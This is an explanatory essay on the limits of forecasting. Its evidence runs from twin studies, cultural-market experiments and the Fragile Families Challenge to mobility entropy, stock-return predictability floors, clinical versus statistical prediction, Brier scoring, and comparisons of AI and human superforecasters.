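The schizophrenia models of Chekroud and colleagues failed on new patients, but nobody could tell why from the failure alone. Remission may depend on things that nobody recorded, or the models may have had too many predictors for too few patients, as Hieronymus and colleagues later suggested. A forecaster sees only the total error and needs other evidence to work out how much of it is irreducible uncertainty and how much is estimation error.

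### Similar starts, different outcomes

Researchers can check how often cases that begin almost identically end differently. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA and usually a childhood home. In 2018 Rikke Hilker and colleagues linked the Danish twin register, with more than 31,000 pairs, to psychiatric records. When one identical twin had schizophrenia, the other had it too in about 33% of cases. For fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other siblings, the figure was 7%.

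The 33% is enough to work out how good a forecast from genes and shared upbringing could ever be. Let p be a pair's risk, given everything the two twins share, and assume that each twin then falls ill or stays well independently of the other. The chance that both fall ill is the average of p². About 1% of people develop schizophrenia, so

average of p² = 0.01 × 0.33 = 0.0033,

and the variance of p is 0.0033 − 0.01² = 0.0032. The variance of the outcome itself is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The best forecast anyone could make from the shared information is p, and its R² is 0.0032 ÷ 0.0099, or about 32%. If one twin's illness helps to bring on the other's, the true figure is lower. Forecasts from the genetic variants found so far do much worse than this, so genetics could still improve them a good deal.

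The other 68% is irreducible only for a forecaster who doesn't know how the twins differ. One may have weighed less at birth or used more cannabis as a teenager. In 1989 Irving Gottesman and Aksel Bertelsen reported that the children of the healthy twins in such pairs had about the same risk of schizophrenia as the children of the ill twins, around 17%. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the healthy twins carried the same genetic risk and that something else kept them well. Twin studies cannot show whether they stayed well by luck or because of something a doctor could have measured.

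In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created near-identical cases. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned each of these people to one of eight "worlds", which all started with zero downloads and kept separate counts.

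If songs succeeded purely on merit, the eight worlds should have ended up with nearly the same hits. To measure the differences, the researchers took each song's share of downloads in each world and averaged the gap between every pair of worlds. A song with 1%, 2% and 6% of the downloads in three worlds would score (1 + 4 + 5) ÷ 3, or 3.3 percentage points. The gaps were larger than those between random halves of the group that chose independently. They were larger still in a second experiment, where the site listed songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

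A song's popularity among people who chose independently partly predicted its success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish at almost any rank. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs among independent listeners but came first in one world and 40th in another.

A game with coloured balls shows how early luck can have a lasting effect. A player starts with one red and one blue ball in an urn, draws one at random, and puts it back with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws the share of red balls settles at some value, but at the start every value between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With coin tosses, the share of heads always settles near 50%. The final share of red balls becomes easier to forecast as the game goes on. If eight of the first ten draws are red, the expected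 final share is about 75%, give or take 12 points.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this kind of unpredictability. But knowing the early downloads would help, as it does with the urn, so the limit applies to forecasts made before the songs come out. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best ones recovered in the long run.

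### Many teams, one dataset

Social scientists can't rerun a child's life, so they more often check whether many different forecasters fail on the same cases. The best-known example is the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest that Lundberg and colleagues followed up. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams used data on 4,242 families, from a child's birth to age 9, to predict six outcomes at age 15. The outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, and whether the household had experienced eviction, hardship, a layoff or job training.

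According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best R² for outcomes other than grades ranged from 0.23 for material hardship to 0.03 for layoffs. Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a regression on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries, which could use thousands of variables, did only slightly better than this regression, and many other entries did worse.

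The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most divergent entries for each outcome were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Combining entries barely improved accuracy. The teams tended to make large errors on the same families, mostly those with unusually high or low outcomes.

A poor choice of method might explain one team's failure, but it is a less likely explanation when 160 teams fail alike. However, all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, so they shared any error that came from having too few cases. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, an expert narrows the variables to 1,000 and knows that they affect grades only singly or in pairs. The model still has to estimate 500,500 numbers, more than 200 for each family.

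To look for missing information, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in the 40 families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the forecast, and the main interviewer did not know which these were. Charles's move to the basement was one of several explanations they found:

- Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the last survey. She began fighting at school and later dropped out.
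- Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after her before school and her grandparents helped the family. She averaged 3.75 against a forecast of 3.04.
- Hennessey fought physically with her mother, who sometimes threw her out of the house. At age 9 she could say only that they were "not very close", the lowest answer available. She averaged 1.25 against a forecast of 2.71.

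No survey at age 9 could have recorded the death of Bella's father. A longer questionnaire could have asked about Lola's neighbour, and one with more detailed answer options could have picked up more of Hennessey's trouble at home. The interviews cannot show how much such questions would improve the forecasts, because it is easy to find a convincing reason for a child's grades afterwards, and other children with helpful neighbours may have done badly.

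The six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested this with 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a regression on the single most useful variable was 0.01.

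Some outcomes were much more predictable. The R² was 0.63 for whether a child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. For height, machine learning did no better than a regression on the child's sex and height percentile at age 9, which also reached 0.62. Machine learning had looked better because the original regression used only the child's sex and had an R² of 0.33.

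Measurement error explains part of the low scores. Scales that combine several survey questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because errors in the individual answers partly cancel out. Cantrell and colleagues also had data on only 2,121 families and used standard methods, so their results don't rule out better predictions from more data or newer models.

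### Entropy and human movement

Information theory gives a ceiling on accuracy that applies to any forecasting method. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) applied it to the phone records of 45,000 people. The records showed which tower had handled each call, which placed the caller within an area of about 3 km² on average. The researchers concluded that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical user's location in the next hour 93% of the time.

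Song and colleagues started from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Someone who is equally likely to be in any of 64 places has an entropy of 6 bits, because it takes six yes-or-no questions to find them. The typical phone user had an entropy of only about 0.8 bits once their past movements were known, since people go back to the same places at the same times. Song and colleagues estimated this with a method from file compression. For each hour, it finds the shortest sequence of places starting there that has not appeared earlier in the record. The more repetitive a person's movements, the longer these sequences are and the lower the entropy.

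An inequality proved by the information theorist Robert Fano turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose the best possible forecaster is right with probability Π, and whenever they are wrong, the person is equally likely to be in any of the other N − 1 places. The entropy H is then

H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the forecast is right, and the last is the uncertainty about where the person is if it is wrong. For a given Π, entropy is highest when the errors are spread evenly over the other locations. The Π that solves the equation is therefore the upper limit on how predictable a person with entropy H can be. With H = 0.8 and N = 64, Π is about 0.93.

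*An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) argues that the high figure mostly reflects people staying where they are. The paper used location data from the phones of 604 participants in a Copenhagen study. With hourly steps and squares 1.7 km wide, the ceiling on forecast accuracy was 95.5%, but always guessing that the person would stay put was right 88.3% of the time. Shorter time steps or larger squares move both numbers closer to 100%.

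The ceiling on accuracy fell to 71.1% when the task was to predict where a person would go next, ignoring how long the person stayed in each place. A simple method that picked the most common next stop after the current one was right 39.8% of the time. The large gap might mean that better algorithms are possible, or that the ceiling is too high.

The estimated ceiling on predictability can also be too low. According to *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018), the compression method usually overestimates entropy, which lowers the ceiling, especially when the record is short or the person visits many places. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) notes that published ceilings disagree and attributes this partly to applying Fano's inequality to movements whose true probabilities are unknown.

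Forecasters sometimes come close to the ceiling. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues put it at 88% for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. Simple models that predicted a person's next location from the most recent ones were right 87% of the time for people whose habits were statistically stable. This is good evidence that little more can be learned from those records. But the ceiling applies only to forecasts made from a person's own past locations, and someone who could also read the person's diary might beat it.

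### A floor under predictability

Economists have tried to estimate how predictable an outcome must be at a minimum, even when every model does badly. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, start from the fact that many forecasting models are weighted sums of past outcomes. Each past outcome includes some noise, with variance σ², and the forecast inherits part of it. The inherited noise has a variance of σ² × L, where L is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test period. The model's error on new data includes this noise as well as the noise in the new outcome, so

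average squared error ≥ σ² × (1 + L).

Since the error is observed and L can be calculated from the predictors alone, this puts an upper limit on σ². The part of the variation that is not noise must then be at least

true R² ≥ (R² + L) ÷ (1 + L),

where R² is the model's observed score against a constant forecast of zero.

Suppose next month's return is forecast as the average of the last ten months' returns. Each of the ten weights is 1/10, so L is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If returns were pure noise around zero, the forecast's R² would be about −10% and the floor would be 0. If its R² is 0 instead, a real pattern must have offset the inherited noise, and the floor is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. Models with thousands of parameters can inherit much more noise. With L at 0.3 and an observed R² of −5%, the floor is 0.25 ÷ 1.3, or about 19%.

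Chen and colleagues applied the formula to monthly US financial data, training models on 1933 to 1989 and testing them on 1990 to 2024. They expanded predictors such as dividend yields and interest rates into as many as 20,000 random combinations. They report that US market returns are at least 20% predictable in principle. After allowing for sampling error, they put the lower bound at 19% with one kind of combination and 9% with another. These results are compatible because the true value could be higher than either bound. But the best model they tried reached an R² of only 2%, in line with the 1% to 2% in earlier studies.

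If the true R² were 20%, an investor who knew the pattern could earn a monthly Sharpe ratio of about √(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 0.5, or 1.7 a year, by the formula that Chen and colleagues use to link the two measures. That is about four times the market's ratio. Traders would normally compete such a profit away, but Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can trade on the pattern because it is too complicated to learn from a few decades of monthly data.

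The floor assumes that the noise has the same variance every month and is independent of earlier months and of the predictors. Share returns fit these assumptions badly, since markets have calm and volatile periods. To reduce the problem, Chen and colleagues divided each series by its recent volatility, cut off extreme values and removed the part that followed from the previous month. The floor held up in their simulations with changing volatility, but the 20% figure applies to the adjusted returns rather than the original ones. They also report the highest floor across models of different sizes, which tends to exaggerate the result because the estimates are noisy.

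Kelly works for the investment firm AQR Capital Management, and Malamud consults for it. They have argued before that very complex models can forecast the market, but other researchers have disputed this. The study already described found such models no better than the historical average, and Stefan Nagel argued in 2025 that their apparent success came from a simple rule that bets on recent returns continuing. These criticisms concern their previous forecasts and do not refute the formula for the floor.

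The best support for the floor comes from the interest rate on US Treasury bills. One version of the formula put the floor at 10% for monthly surprises in the rate. An ordinary model reached 5%, and a more flexible one that selected its own predictors reached 10%. Nobody has yet built a model that comes near the floor for market returns.

### How one limit moved

A working forecast proves that an outcome is predictable, but failed forecasts can't prove that it is unpredictable, because someone may later measure something new that helps. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, a Dutch contest to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

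In one part of the contest, 12 teams had government records on about 6 million people aged 18 to 45, covering income, jobs, housing and family. Sivak and colleagues scored the entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The best entry used an ensemble of decision trees, a long-established method, and had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. Two other entries had an F1 of 0.57. One was based on life2vec, which began as a model of the life histories of six million Danes (*LifeSentence*, 2026), and the other was a language model trained on life histories written out in words.

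The forecasts showed the usual signs of having reached a limit. Very different methods scored about the same, and the top five entries all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the best model on samples of different sizes, its score hardly improved beyond about 100,000 people. Unlike the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge, these teams had enough cases to rule out a shortage of data as the main problem.

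The other part of the contest used survey data, with only 987 people in the training set, and the best entry had an F1 of 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the result from the registers. On the same group of people, the survey model also had a smaller squared error.

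The main difference was that the survey asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A regression on that answer alone scored 0.64, compared with 0.25 for one on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children, and most of the survey entries did not beat the regression on intentions. The limit the teams reached with the registers therefore came from what the records left out, and millions more cases would not have raised it much.

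Sivak and colleagues then estimated how accurate the forecasts could become with better information. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions the forecaster knew perfectly, and left conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. Suppose a couple has a 10% chance each month of conceiving a child who is later born. For the birth to fall within three years, they must conceive in the first 27 months, and 0.9²⁷, or about 6%, of such couples will not. At 5% a month, 25% will not. In both cases, a forecaster who knew only the couples' plans could not predict which couples these would be.

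The simulated ceiling for the survey was an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94, depending on how many births follow contraceptive failure. The simulation leaves out people who change their minds or separate, so the real ceiling for a forecast made three years ahead is probably lower. It also treats differences in fertility between couples of the same age as luck. Sivak and colleagues accept that genetic or health data might explain some of these differences, which would raise the ceiling. Meteorologists' two-week limit could also be revised, since it came from models of what forecasters could know.

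## What skill a forecaster can have

Some forecasters come much closer than others to the best forecast their information allows. Experience and confidence can both be misleading signs of this skill, though people often rely on them.

### When experience teaches

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions are often excellent. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when two conditions are met. The environment must contain cues with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

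On this account, skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and found a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

Chess players meet both conditions. Every piece is visible, similar positions recur, and a player finds out within hours whether a plan worked. Masters learn to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Weather forecasters also meet both, since today's observations help predict tomorrow's weather and they can check their forecasts a day later. They are better at forecasting temperature and rain than hail, because hail gives them less practice.

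Stock pickers get more feedback than almost anyone, but they lack regular cues because prices already reflect most of what is publicly known. More generally, Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

Psychotherapists can learn to make some predictions better than others. A therapist can see within seconds whether a remark has upset a patient, and can learn from that. Learning to predict whether the patient will relapse in two years is harder, because the therapist finds out late or never. A patient who stops coming may have recovered, or may have found another therapist. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise. They think it makes professionals overconfident, because success with short-term judgements leads them to trust their long-term ones.

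Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different kinds of task. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Experts tended to do better when what they judged did not change, and worse when it was human behaviour. Weather does change, but quick feedback can evidently make up for that.

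The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if it gives accurate feedback and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or misleading. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), his example of a kind environment was meteorology. His best-known example of a wicked one was an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. His forecasts kept coming true, so experience could only make him more confident. Psychiatrists face the opposite problem when their treatment prevents a death they feared, because the forecast then appears wrong. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, uses the distinction to argue that people should build kind systems.

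A forecaster's confidence is weak evidence that the two conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. They forecast outcomes ranging from success in education to reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

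William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas were clearly better than the clinicians in 63 studies, about as good in 65, and worse in 8. They were about 10% more accurate on average, and did especially well on some psychiatric outcomes, including suicide attempts and the length of hospital stays.

Formulas gain much of this advantage by being consistent. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, giving each of 11 test scales the weight that the clinician seemed to give it. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same weights every time.

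Suppose a clinician's underlying rule has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, but half of the variation in the clinician's ratings comes from tiredness, mood and other random factors. The ratings then have a correlation of 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28, with the outcome. A formula that recovers the underlying rule has a correlation of 0.4, so it accounts for 16% of the variation in the outcome instead of 8%.

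Statistics about a group matter to an individual patient. Someone who will have only one operation in their life should still prefer the one that 95% of patients survive to the one that 70% survive. Many clinicians object that a group statistic cannot apply to one patient, but Grove and Meehl reject this and the other common objections in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

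Meehl himself raised a better objection to relying on formulas. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Tuesday evening, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore it. However, clinicians may see such exceptions where there are none. In the 136 studies, they did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews, even though one would expect interviews to help them find real exceptions.

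Kahneman and Klein think the studies show less about human ability than people assume, because most of the tasks had only weak cues, and people generally find strong, simple cues where they exist. A formula needs the right variables, a reliably measurable outcome, many similar cases, and stable conditions. Psychiatry often lacks several of these. Even a formula that beats the clinicians can be too weak to act on, as with the suicide-risk models.

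### Scoring a probability

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring forecasts that state a probability. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)².

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of

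0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*² = (*p* − 0.3)² + 0.21,

which is lowest when *p* is 0.3. Exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, a tester groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, so it measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events.

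The table shows four forecasters of an event with a base rate of 30%. Three of them sort the cases into two groups, which are equal in size for the middle two forecasters.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 10% for one half of the cases and 50% for the other, and is right about both frequencies | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
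| Sorts the cases in the same way, but says 0% and 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Says 0% or 100% and is always right | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

The overconfident forecaster in the third row knows as much as the one in the second, but scores worse than someone who repeats the base rate. The second forecaster's score of 0.17 may be the best possible. If nothing in the available information separates the cases within each half, all of the 0.17 is irreducible uncertainty. Measured against the base rate, the second forecaster has an R² of 1 − 0.17 ÷ 0.21, or 19%.

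A forecaster can get a perfect score of 0 on reproducible software. If 30% of a set of inputs make a program fail, a tester who has run each input once knows which ones will fail the next time.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because the score depends partly on the base rate of the outcome. A forecaster with no skill who gives every discharged psychiatric patient the base rate for suicide, 0.5% a year, scores about 0.005, where 0 is perfect.

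Weather forecasters can be well calibrated about rain they cannot foresee, because they need to know only how often it rains on days of a certain kind, not which of those days will be wet. In 1977 Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that forecasters in Chicago were already very well calibrated about rain. Ensembles help by estimating the probability of rain, and frequent feedback helps forecasters correct their estimates. After 200 forecasts of 30%, chance alone would typically move the observed frequency by only about 3 points, so a forecaster who sees rain on 40% of those days can tell that the forecasts were too low. A specialist in coups or wars might need a lifetime to collect 200 such forecasts.

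### Political forecasts and tournaments

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. His results, published in 2005, covered about 82,000 probabilities. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average the experts did worse than if they had given all three answers the same probability. They were no better at long-term political forecasts than well-informed newspaper readers, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

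Kahneman and Klein conclude from this that long-term political forecasting is impossible, because history is too complex. They point out that the 20th century would clearly have been different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

At shorter lead times, some people do have skill. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, began a tournament in which five university-based teams forecast world events, mostly less than a year ahead. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, with thousands of volunteers. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the project beat a control group's combined forecast by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The project also beat the other teams by 30% to 70%, and IARPA dropped those teams after two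 years.

The project called the best 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% the following year, whereas only about 2% would have by luck alone. About an hour of training, on topics such as starting from a base rate, improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

Accuracy still declined with lead time. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were about as accurate as ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts five years ahead.

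Subject expertise seems to improve forecasts less than one might expect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the shorter-term questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on these questions.

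### AI forecasters

AI forecasting systems usually combine a language model with software that searches for news, breaks a question into parts and averages several forecasts. In 2024 they were clearly worse than the best human forecasters. By late 2026 the best systems were about level with them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests language models on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. When it started in 2024, superforecasters easily beat the best model. In 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the paper projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

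Parity came slightly earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already caught up by May on questions drawn from data series, such as economic statistics, where looking up a base rate helps a lot. Questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, took longer. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters still led on these by 80.3 to 75.8 on 13 April, on an index that gives 50 to someone who always says 50% and 100 to a perfect forecaster. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions as well.

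The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. Because scores depend on the questions, the institute has to estimate how those people would have done on the 2026 questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems with past human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute also accepts that its estimate grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

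The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving its professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions in the same season. In the spring of 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The ten bots that did best on the other questions formed the opposing team. For a yes-or-no question that resolves as yes, the score is

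100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
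| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The best individual people were still slightly ahead of the best individual bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ranks bots and professionals together. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

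Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August and that AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that models could not compete with the best people. AI systems have weaknesses that these contests don't test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Specialists Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind superforecasters on these questions.

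### Leaked answers and borrowed prices

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test a system on past questions. They tell it to use only what people knew on a certain date, but the model may have learned the outcome in training, as in Wang's test on earnings announcements. Searches can also leak the answer, because a search engine that returns only articles from before March may still return a page that its publisher updated in June.

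Even a small leak can make a close comparison unreliable. In 2025 AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, reported that its system had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. If leaks gave away the answers to 3% of typical questions, the score would improve by about 0.003, the entire gap. The developers also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system was better or worse than the market.

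Live questions prevent this kind of leak, but nobody can later repeat the test under the same conditions. Also, on market questions, a forecaster who copies the current price will score as well as the market without knowing anything. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 scored worse than the price they had been given. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest.

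A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still add information that the price lacks. Suppose the price is typically 5 points away from the best possible probability, a forecaster is typically 8 points away, and their errors are unrelated. A weighted average of the two, with 72% of the weight on the price and 28% on the forecaster, will typically be 4.2 points away. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) looked for this kind of gain in 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found almost none from the leading models, with no increase with model size. Superforecasters added more than ten times as much, but the data included only one round with human forecasts.

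Some developers nevertheless report large profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the founder of a forecasting company whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Unlike a forecaster being scored on a benchmark, a trader can skip any question where the price looks right, and an AI can search hundreds of small markets a week for wrong prices. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his system had already made the easiest profits and similar systems were competing for the rest. The same would follow from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about research costs.

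Parity with people may also be close to the limit of what anyone can forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error is irreducible. The results of 2026 fit this view, but they would look the same if AI had reached the human level and were still improving. The prediction is strongest if AI and people have the same information. An AI that reads hundreds of sources in five minutes may have more, and in the Dutch births contest one extra survey question moved the apparent limit.

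### A miss in one direction

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he underestimated it too. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

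The same thing had happened in the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year, and AI had solved one by November.

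Events that a forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20, so one such surprise is weak evidence of a fault. A long run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence, although these forecasts all depend on one trend and so aren't independent tests. Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that every forecaster shares. Suppose each forecaster's error has a personal part and a shared part, both typically 10 points. Averaging 100 forecasters reduces the personal part to about 1 point but leaves the shared part at 10.

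One likely source of the shared error is the habit of putting extra weight on the status quo. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters do this because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in its spring tournament resolved as no. For AI benchmarks, expecting little change has worked poorly, and extending the recent trend has worked better. Some specialists Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem. Forecasters who now correct for past underestimates would overshoot if progress slowed, and 18 months of a single trend is too short a record to show how large the correction should be.

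## How far to trust an automated system

Knowing how accurate a system has been does not settle how much to rely on it for the task at hand. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust calibrated when a person relies on a system as much as its reliability at that task justifies. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on the system in conditions it cannot handle, and too little leads to disuse, in which they reject help that would have improved their work.

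Lee and See also think trust should be specific to the task and conditions. A driver may be right to trust a car's lane-keeping on a dry motorway and wrong to trust it in snow. Chatbots make this harder because one program writes a sorting routine, a prognosis and a share tip in the same fluent style.

### When to check an answer

How reliable a system needs to be depends on whether anyone can check its output before acting on it. A programmer can test a piece of code, and a proof checker can verify every step of a proof. Nobody can check a forecast of relapse within two years, or of next month's share price, until the time has passed. Many outputs contain both kinds of statement. A report recommending a share may include last year's revenue, which a reader can look up in the company's accounts, and a price target, which the reader can't check in advance.

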